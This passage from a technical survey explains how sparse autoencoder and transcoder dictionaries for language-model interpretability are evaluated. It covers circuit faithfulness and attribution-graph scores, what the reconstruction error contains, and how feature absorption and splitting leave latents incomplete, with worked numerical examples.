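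Write $m$ for this difference, $M$ for the intact model, $C$ for the model with every unit outside the circuit ablated, $\bar{C}$ for the model with the circuit itself ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the model with all units ablated. To ablate a unit here means to fix it at its average activation over a dataset. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

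A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the preference averages 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If it averages 4.6 with only the circuit left, the faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it averages 3.4 with only the circuit ablated, the completeness is (3.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.6. The circuit alone restores 90% of the preference lost to full ablation, but the rest of the model restores 60% without it. An explanation that names only the circuit therefore leaves out another way the model can produce the same answer.

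Because $m$ is a difference, a circuit can be fully faithful and still predict badly. If ablation lowered the logits of both "are" and "is" by 10, $m$ would not change, although the model might now prefer some unrelated word. Miller and others, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, found that faithfulness scores can also change a great deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation method.

Measuring a dictionary's coverage also requires deciding how to treat its reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues, who use these measures to compare latents with neurons, follow the usual practice of including the error in the circuit as a unit if it matters enough to the task. Some of the circuit's faithfulness may then come from the error, which has no description, so a high score does not show that the latents alone account for the behaviour.

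### Scores for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues developed measures that count the error separately. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of how the input tokens lead to the output. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings of the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes, which represent what the dictionary did not reconstruct at each layer and token. Adding the errors back makes the graph's output match the original model's exactly. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it.

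The strength of each connection is its direct effect on the receiving node. The researchers take absolute values and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another along all paths is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines two scores that follow from this. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from latents or embeddings rather than errors, averaged with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the paths from embeddings to output that run entirely through latents. Higher is better for both scores, unlike completeness in a circuit, where lower is better.

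In a small graph, the output might get 0.8 of its input from one latent and 0.2 from an error node. The latent might get 0.7 of its input from an embedding and 0.3 from another error node. The output has a weight of 1 and the latent a weight of 0.8, so the completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 0.76. The replacement score is lower, at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because it counts only paths from the embedding to the output that contain no error node.

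Long paths therefore lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of per-layer transcoders with the same total of 10 million latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If about 80% of the input at every step came from latents, paths of those lengths would give replacement scores of roughly 0.60 and 0.44, so shorter paths could explain much of the gap in replacement scores.

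Shorter paths are less clearly an improvement. On a prompt about capitals, the ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into latents in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model builds up the concept layer by layer, the higher-scoring graph describes a process the model does not use. The scores also leave out how the model decides where to attend, because the method takes the attention patterns on each prompt as given.

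The graph scores can rank dictionaries differently from reconstruction error. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, one dictionary had a worse normalised error than another (0.167 against 0.162) but scored higher for both completeness and replacement on graphs from 300 conversations.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so people usually read a pruned one. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors when they score the pruned graph. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The dictionary therefore did capture some of the activity missing from the pruned graph.

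| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | Error in the activations | Whether the error affects the output; poor reconstruction outside one dominant direction |
| Rise in cross-entropy | Average harm to predictions of real text | Changes that cancel out; rare but severe failures |
| KL divergence | Average change in the model's predictions | Rare failures; a right output reached by a different route |
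| Loss recovered | Whether the reconstruction is better than zeros | The size of the damage, unless the paper gives the intact and zeroed losses |
| Compute equivalent | How serious a rise in loss is for a strong model | Which features are missing, and how many |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | Whether the chosen units can produce one behaviour | Other routes to the same behaviour; the role of the error, if it counts as a unit |
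| Completeness of a circuit (lower is better) | Other routes outside the chosen units | Whether the chosen units are enough by themselves |
| Completeness score of a graph (higher is better) | Direct input from errors to influential nodes | How errors add up along a path; the causes of attention patterns |
| Replacement score of a graph | An error anywhere along a path | Whether the model takes the same steps; the causes of attention patterns |

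## What is in the part that a dictionary fails to reconstruct?

FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, not what it contains. The error might be noise that the model doesn't use, in which case losing it would do no harm. It might consist of features for which the dictionary has no latents, in which case a wider dictionary would eventually find them. Or the activations might contain structure that a few fixed directions cannot represent, however wide the dictionary is. The evidence points to a mixture, and in large dictionaries, extra width seems able to remove only a small share of the error.

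### How the error changes with width

If missing features were the whole problem, the error would keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grew. Gao and colleagues instead found that a power law with a constant added fitted their errors substantially better than a power law alone. The constant is a floor, which the error approaches but never crosses. In their fit for GPT-4, the floor depends only on $k$, the number of latents active on each token:

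$$\text{floor}(k) = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

This gives an FVU of about 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.18 for $k = 128$. The error is therefore irreducible only in that widening the dictionary at a fixed $k$ does not remove it. The formula holds for small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the activation dimension.

Gao and colleagues had not expected the error to have a floor and suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise. They trained dictionaries on pure Gaussian noise of the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that error scaled as dictionary width to the power of about −0.04 on noise and −0.26 on real activations. Doubling the width would then remove about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on activations, so the error from noise would look like a floor at any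 practical width.

A similar floor appears in Gemma 2 9B. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the FVU of dictionaries for its layer 20, with an L0 near 60, as

$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where $W$ is the width. A dictionary with 16,384 latents has an FVU of about 0.31 on this curve, and one with 1,048,576 has about 0.22. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide removes less than a third of the error.

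The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation from dictionaries with at most a million latents, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that such a constant is not a proven limit for all methods. Whether the floor is real may not matter much in practice, because even under a power law drawn through the same two points without the constant, halving the error of the million-latent dictionary would take almost 4,000 times as many latents. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error at a given $k$.

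### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues then looked for structure in the error. They tested 329 released dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma dictionaries come from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, and the others come from a similar collection, Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and left out the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

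The simplest predictor estimates the squared length of the error as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. Its $R^2$, the share of the variance it accounts for, was between 70% and 95%, though it was lower in the first few layers and dropped steeply in the last few.

We would expect a high $R^2$ if the error consisted of missing features. Suppose the error contains two perpendicular features, each either off or on, with strengths 3 and 2. Its squared length is 9 when only the first is on, 4 when only the second is on, and 13 when both are. Three times the error's coordinate along the first feature plus twice its coordinate along the second gives exactly these values. If the error were instead Gaussian noise centred on zero, no weighted sum of its coordinates would correlate with its squared length.

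The $R^2$ may also be high because some kinds of text are harder to reconstruct, and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can often identify the kind of text. Engels and colleagues found that simpler predictors, such as the token's identity, the number of active latents and the model's loss, did much worse outside the first few layers. This rules out the most obvious forms of difficulty but not all of them. Small and large dictionaries also reconstruct mostly the same tokens badly.

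Predicting the whole error vector is a stricter test. The researchers fitted a matrix $B$ so that $Bx$ comes as close as possible to the error $\varepsilon$. The $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. This $R^2$ is averaged over coordinates, so a coordinate with little variance counts as much as one with a lot. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that it is therefore not quite the share of the total error that $Bx$ predicts.

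Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but $B$ does more than correct their length. If it did only that, its prediction would point almost exactly along the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the actual figure was about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that there are large subspaces that the dictionaries mostly fail to learn.

### Linear and nonlinear error

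The matrix splits the error into a linear part, $Bx$, and a nonlinear remainder:

$$\varepsilon = Bx + \varepsilon_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part stayed at about 12% of the activations' variance at every dictionary width when L0 was near 60. It was also roughly constant across widths in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the other layers the researchers examined, it fell somewhat as width increased, but few dictionaries were available for those layers. The nonlinear part was smaller when L0 was higher.

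Combining this constant with the width fit divides the variance in layer 20 as follows:

| Share of variance | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Unlimited width, if the fits hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed | 0.689 | 0.781 | 0.814 |
| Linear error that shrinks with width | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linear error that remains | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |

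Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part of the error to features that the dictionary has not yet learned. On these numbers, that part makes up 40% of the error in the smaller dictionary but 15% in the larger one. The nonlinear part's share grows from 39% to 56%, although its absolute size does not change.

To explain why two parts of the error remain, the researchers model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which is present on most tokens and does not fit into a low-dimensional subspace. If the dictionary learns the $m$ most common features, the error is

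$$\varepsilon = \sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i + D(x) + I(x)$$

The sum contains the features still missing from the dictionary, each with a direction $y_i$ and a strength $w_i$. $D(x)$ is the dense component, and $I(x)$ is the error the dictionary introduces by getting the direction or strength of a learned feature slightly wrong. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error is mostly missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error is mostly $I(x)$.

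They tested this on artificial data with known contents. They used a dictionary's own reconstructions as the activations, hid some of its latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to imitate the dense and introduced terms. The estimates correlated with the amount of noise at 0.98 for the dense term and 0.90 for the introduced term. The method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead, so the interpretation depends on real features being arranged somewhat like a dictionary's latents.

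The two parts behave slightly differently. The length of the nonlinear error is harder to predict from the activation. The researchers also trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from a 16,384-latent dictionary. The one trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the other. In a detection test of 1,000 random latents from each new dictionary, descriptions of latents from the nonlinear-error dictionary were about five percentage points less accurate.

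This is evidence that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features, but it does not show that dictionaries cannot capture it. A dictionary trained on it still explained about 41% of its variance, and the latents were only slightly harder to describe. It is unclear how close to 41% a dictionary could get on pure noise.

If the dictionary introduces the nonlinear error, a better encoder might reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that builds the reconstruction one latent at a time. With the same number of latents, total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Poor choices by the encoder are therefore not the main cause of the nonlinear error, although the learned directions could still be wrong.

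Their second attempt used dictionaries from other parts of the model to predict the error in layer 20. Reconstructions of the earlier residual stream, and of the attention and MLP outputs that are added to it, predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. The layer's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but some of this is expected because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

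### Is the error harmless?

Engels and colleagues tested whether the later layers use the structure in the error by adding either its linear or its nonlinear part back to the reconstruction and measuring how far the model's loss recovered. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. Losing either part harms the model's performance, and losing both does the kind of damage that left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

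An early test suggested that dictionary errors are unusually harmful. In GPT-2 small, replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated this experiment on about two million tokens and got the same result.

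But a random direction is an unrealistic comparison. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, whereas a random vector spreads its length evenly over all of them. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had already tried more realistic directions in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They found that moving an activation towards another real activation affected GPT-2's output more than moving it towards an artificial one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance, though they did not test dictionary errors.

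Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in that comparison too. Moving from $x$ towards $x'$ adds some of $x'$ but also removes some of $x$, and the removal itself has a large effect. They instead moved $x$ along the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$, by the length of the dictionary's error, using both real activations and random ones with matching covariance. The effect on the output was generally close to that of the reconstruction, and almost the same in layer 6. Heimersheim and Mendel later added a note that they had become less confident in their result.

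Engels and colleagues summarise these replies as showing that the effect disappears. This slightly overstates the result, because Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers. The replies also don't show that the errors are harmless, since a reconstruction error does roughly as much damage as an equally large shift made from the contents of unrelated text. We would not expect that if the dictionary dropped only noise that has no effect on the model's output.

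How much harm an error does also depends on how the dictionary was trained. End-to-end dictionaries are trained to preserve the model's output rather than the activation. Their reconstruction errors are usually larger, but Lee and Heimersheim found that moving activations in the direction of those errors had little effect up to a distance of about 50, beyond which the effect rose sharply. The average distance between two activations in the layer they tested is about 82.

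*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a study by Braun and others showing that ordinary training can waste latents on variance that hardly affects the model's output. An ordinary dictionary had 593 latents close to one high-variance direction, while an end-to-end dictionary had two. Replacing the activation's value along this direction with a value from other text barely changed the output, except on the first token.

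Conversely, a component with little of the variance can strongly affect a model's output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports another experiment, on a proprietary model, in which researchers isolated the component of a concept's activation that most directly affects which words the model is likely to produce. This component held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for that of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else instead. The researchers did not test whether dictionaries reconstruct this component, so it is unclear how much of it ends up in the error.

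### What training on narrower text recovers

If part of the error consists of missing features, a dictionary should do better when it has fewer features to learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested this in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries. The medical dictionaries explained about 15% to 20% more variance at every L0 and also recovered more of the model's loss.

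A linear map from the activation could also predict less of the medical dictionaries' error than of Gemma Scope's, as we would expect if the medical dictionaries had learned some of the features in Gemma Scope's linear error. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the Gemma Scope latents active on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

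O'Neill and colleagues found, however, that the nonlinear part made up a higher fraction of the variance in their dictionaries than in Gemma Scope's, even though the total error was smaller. Specialising therefore seems to recover missing features without fixing whatever causes the nonlinear error. The gain is also limited to the chosen domain. Most of the training text came from exam questions in a uniform format, so it is unclear how well the result would carry over to more varied medical writing.

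A general dictionary is most likely to miss rare features. O'Neill and colleagues point to the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that, on artificial data with known features, dictionaries recovered almost only the most frequent ones.

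### Dense and curved structure

Dense structure is hard to represent with a dictionary that can use only a few latents at a time. A component present on every token takes up at least one of a TopK dictionary's $k$ active latents on every token, and a component spread over hundreds of dimensions would take up far more. Training may then reach a lower loss by leaving most of the component in the error.

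Massive activations create a dominant direction, which is a simple case of dense structure because it has only one dimension. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, standard dictionaries with 64 active latents left between 12% and 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Removing the direction from the activations before training and adding it back to the finished reconstruction reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the direction is most dominant, and by between 0.8% and 4.9% in the other models tested. Most of the error therefore remains even when one dense direction is handled separately. Engels and colleagues suggest giving dictionaries an additional channel for several dense directions at once.

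Other features vary continuously and do not lie along a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that activations for temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B lie along smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from the average position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect what the model does.

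A circle shows what a dictionary can do with such a feature. Four latents, pointing in opposite pairs along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point on the circle exactly with at most two active at once. Alternatively, $n$ latents can point to evenly spaced places around the circle, with only the nearest one active. The unexplained fraction of the variance is then

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

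which is 18% for four latents, 5% for eight and 1.3% for sixteen. This second solution, known as tiling, needs more latents but fewer active ones. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained dictionaries on such a circle and found that tiling it with more, sparser latents could slightly reduce the total training loss.

Tiling a circle with latents leaves no floor on the error, which keeps falling as the number of latents $n$ grows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the same point about curved features in general. The error falls more slowly on surfaces with more dimensions, roughly as $n^{-2/d}$ for $d$ dimensions. With six dimensions, doubling the number of latents would remove about a fifth of the error. The shrinking part of the error in Gemma 2 9B falls at close to this rate, so we cannot tell from the width fit alone whether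 new latents represent missing features or cover known ones more finely.

Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two solutions in Llama 3.1 8B. Many overlapping latents fire for each point, and only some of them are selective for one part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues note that a dictionary with low reconstruction error must still preserve the curve's shape, even if no single latent reveals it. Curved features may therefore be a better explanation for latents that describe only fragments of a concept than for the variance that dictionaries miss.

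## How do feature splitting and absorption leave clean latents incomplete?

A latent can capture only part of a concept even when every feature is a single direction and the dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly. Training for sparsity encourages absorption, where a specific latent fires in place of a general one, and splitting, where several narrower latents each cover part of a concept.

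### How sparsity produces absorption

Suppose a model represents a general concept P, such as "starts with S", and a specific concept C, such as the word "short", as perpendicular directions of length 1. C never occurs without P, so the activation is P + C on "short" and P on other S-words.

The obvious dictionary has one latent with direction P and one with direction C. On "short" both fire with strength 1, so L0 is 2 and the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is also 2. If we replace the second direction with $(P + C)/\sqrt{2}$, that latent alone can reproduce P + C by firing at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The first latent must then not fire on "short", so we change its encoder direction from P to P − C, which gives 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short". The reconstruction is still exact, but on "short" L0 has fallen from 2 to 1 and the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41.

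Training can reach this solution gradually. If the second latent takes over only a fraction $\delta$ of P, the penalty on "short" is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the effect its name and proved the same result for directions that can vary in length. A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but it can use only $k$ latents per token, and absorption frees one of them to reconstruct something else.

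Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature could fire only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not fire if both features were present. Absorption was partial under looser conditions. If the general feature varied in strength, its latent typically fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 when both were present. If the specific feature occurred by itself 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both were present, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy, although it is weaker without one.

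### Absorption in language models

Testing a real model for absorption requires a concept whose instances are all known, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the residual stream at the word the model had to classify. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. In each Gemma Scope dictionary, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

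In every dictionary, these latents were worse than the probes at identifying first letters. The latents tended to have high precision (specificity) and low recall (sensitivity) when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high.

A latent can lose recall when a more specific latent fires in its place. In a 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", but latent 1085 fires on variants of that word. Latent 1085 has only about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine similarity with the S probe, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating latent 1085 weakened the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than ablating any other latent did, but the effect was no longer significant when the S direction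 was removed from latent 1085 first. The description "the word 'short'" is therefore right about when latent 1085 fires but omits its contribution to the answer "S".

To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed if the probe correctly classified its first letter, the letter's main latents were all inactive, and one other latent pointing partly along the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified tokens that were absorbed. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed concept. The method also fails after layer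 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved information about the letter to the position where the model answers.

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the ablation with a calculation that works in every layer. They measure how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute less than the activation contains, the absorption score for that token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

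where $M$ is the main latents' contribution and $A$ is the contribution of the absorbing latents. If the main latent contributes 3 and two others contribute 0.5 each, the score is 0.25, whereas the original method would count no absorption because the main latent still fires. The newer measure may err in the other direction. With its default settings, any other latent that contributes a positive amount counts as absorbing, even if it points only slightly towards the probe.

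Absorption rates seem to vary greatly between models. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in BatchTopK dictionaries, which apply the TopK limit to a batch of tokens instead of each token separately. With 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active per token, the rate was 0.19 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In layer 20 of two larger models, it was 0.15 for Llama 3 8B and less than 0.01 for Qwen3-8B.

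### Why the explanation score barely changes

Absorption lowers a latent's recall, but explanation scores seldom detect this because the missed cases are rare in random text. In a hypothetical example, 8% of tokens start with S, and a latent fires on 95% of those and on nothing else. The latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.95, and the S tokens it misses make up 0.4% of all tokens.

A test with 100 active tokens and 100 randomly chosen silent ones would include a missed S-word about one time in three. A judge who applied the description "starts with S" perfectly would be wrong only on those words, so the expected score would be 0.998. If the latent missed half of all S-words, the missed words would make up about 4% of the silent tokens, and the expected score would still be 0.98. A test on whole passages would detect even less, because a passage that contains "short" usually contains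 other S-words on which the latent does fire.

Researchers can measure a latent's recall directly for words that start with S because they can list all of those words. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that reliable labels exist for only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model, so researchers can't easily test most latents this way.

Dictionaries with more absorption can score better on the usual measures. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionary width from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, explanation scores and the fraction of loss recovered generally rose. Absorption worsened in every design they tested, although only slightly in Matryoshka dictionaries, whose training discourages it.

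### Split and composed latents

Wider dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". To detect such splits, they train a probe on a letter's best latent, then add latents one at a time. A latent counts as part of the split if adding it raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

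Splitting is only one effect of making a dictionary wider. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries find a unique and complete set of indivisible units. They trained eight dictionaries, with widths from 768 to 98,304, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An added latent lowers the reconstruction error if it carries information the smaller dictionary lacks. It raises the error if the smaller dictionary already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

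Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually lowered the error. By that criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, or 43%, had no counterpart in the 768-latent dictionary. One of them fires on "make sure". The small dictionary's squared error was 2.70 on other text and 3.29 on text that activates this latent. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. This suggests that part of a small dictionary's error comes from features it has no latent for.

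The other latents resembled ones in the small dictionary, but some resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which fire for each object. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to fire. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser but contains no new information. Its latent for blue squares would be easy to describe and could fire on every blue square, but no latent in that dictionary would represent blue on its own.

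To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including science, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many of the parts also resembled latents in ordinary dictionaries similar in size to the meta-SAE.

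However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein latent may be partly a combination of general concepts and partly specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues tested two models and no very large dictionaries, and within that range they found no width at which the latents were both complete and indivisible.

### Training changes that reduce absorption

A Matryoshka dictionary consists of nested groups of latents, and each group, from the smallest to the full dictionary, must reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest group has no room for a latent for "short", its "starts with S" latent has to fire on that word too.

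Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption and did best on most tests of whether latents separate concepts when L0 was between 40 and 200. Their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries. At an L0 above 200, Matryoshka dictionaries were often no better than other designs.

Jin and colleagues developed another method, C²R, which penalizes pairs of latents with similar directions. The penalty for each pair is the sum of the L2 norms of the two latents' activations over a batch, weighted by how similar their directions are.

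Suppose a batch contains 100 S-words, five of which are "short". Absorption lowers the ordinary sparsity penalty from 100 + 5 = 105 to 95 + 5√2, or about 102. It raises the pair penalty, before weighting, from √100 + √5, or about 12.2, to √95 + √10, or about 12.9. This difference depends on the general concept often occurring without the specific one. If 95 of the 100 words were "short", absorption would lower both penalties.

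Jin and colleagues trained each kind of dictionary five times on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Their KL score is like loss recovered but uses KL divergence, so a score of 1 means the predictions don't change.

| Dictionary | Absorption (lower is better) | KL score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.931 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.931 |

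Absorption fell by about two thirds with C²R and by four fifths in the Matryoshka dictionaries, but the average explanation score stayed the same to three decimal places. The evidence that C²R reduces splitting is weaker. The average number of latents per letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04, but the confidence intervals overlap.

In some other experiments, adding C²R did raise the score, from 0.932 to 0.957 in layer 20 of the same model and from 0.876 to 0.923 in a TopK dictionary for layer 12. Each average comes from only 128 latents, so some of these differences may be noise. In another variant, where the penalty ignored whether the two directions were similar, the explanation score rose to 0.987, the highest in that comparison, while the KL score dropped to 0.844. The latents were easier to describe, but the dictionary preserved the model's predictions much less well.

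### When L0 is too low

Latents can mix concepts even when neither implies the other. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained dictionaries on artificial data with five features, two of which were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, the latents took on a negative amount of that direction instead. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter direction because the two seldom occur together.

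These mixed latents reduce the reconstruction error. In a larger experiment with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. Choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal L0 would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents, though many other latents were still correct.

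Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether a single correct value exists. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured how strongly latent directions overlap with arbitrary activations, since a clean latent should overlap little with most of them. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also performed best near that value on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many released dictionaries have an L0 below 100, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too low.

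Lower L0 values do better on other tests. The first-letter latents in *A is for Absorption* had the best F1 scores at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, and found that sparser dictionaries are often easier for people to interpret. The best L0 seems to depend on the concept and the task, and good explanation scores don't guarantee that L0 is high enough.

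### When splitting is useful

Splitting can be a legitimate refinement. Chanin and colleagues note that separate latents for capital and lowercase L are easy to identify, and that whether one latent or two is more useful may depend on the context. Someone studying spelling may want a single latent for the letter, while someone studying capitalisation needs separate ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

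Jin and colleagues object that splitting hides the general concept the model uses and takes up latents that could represent something new. The first objection applies only if later layers treat the pieces as one concept, which we can't determine by counting the pieces. If later layers respond differently to capital and lowercase letters, separate latents for the two describe the model better than a single latent would.

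Researchers can also reassemble a split concept by grouping several latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* for dictionaries trained on the image models CLIP and DINOv2. For each attribute that people had labelled in the images, they chose the latent that matched it best, then added latents that covered the remaining cases until the match stopped improving. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single latents did.

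Klotz and colleagues then tested the groups on pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. Wider dictionaries matched the labels better, but their groups tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. A group can fit the labels by including latents for things that tend to occur with the attribute, such as a typical background. Moderate widths gave the best balance between matching the labels and responding to the change.

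Absorbed concepts are harder to reassemble, because the missing cases may be scattered over many latents whose descriptions don't mention the concept. Ablating the "starts with S" latent leaves the S direction in "short" untouched, and a circuit that includes only that latent omits part of how the model spells. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may therefore take many more latents than expected. They suggest that absorption might also reveal which specific latents belong under which general one, because an absorbing latent adds the general concept to the reconstruction even though its encoder does not detect that concept.

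## Do good scores and good reconstruction show that the model's own features were found?

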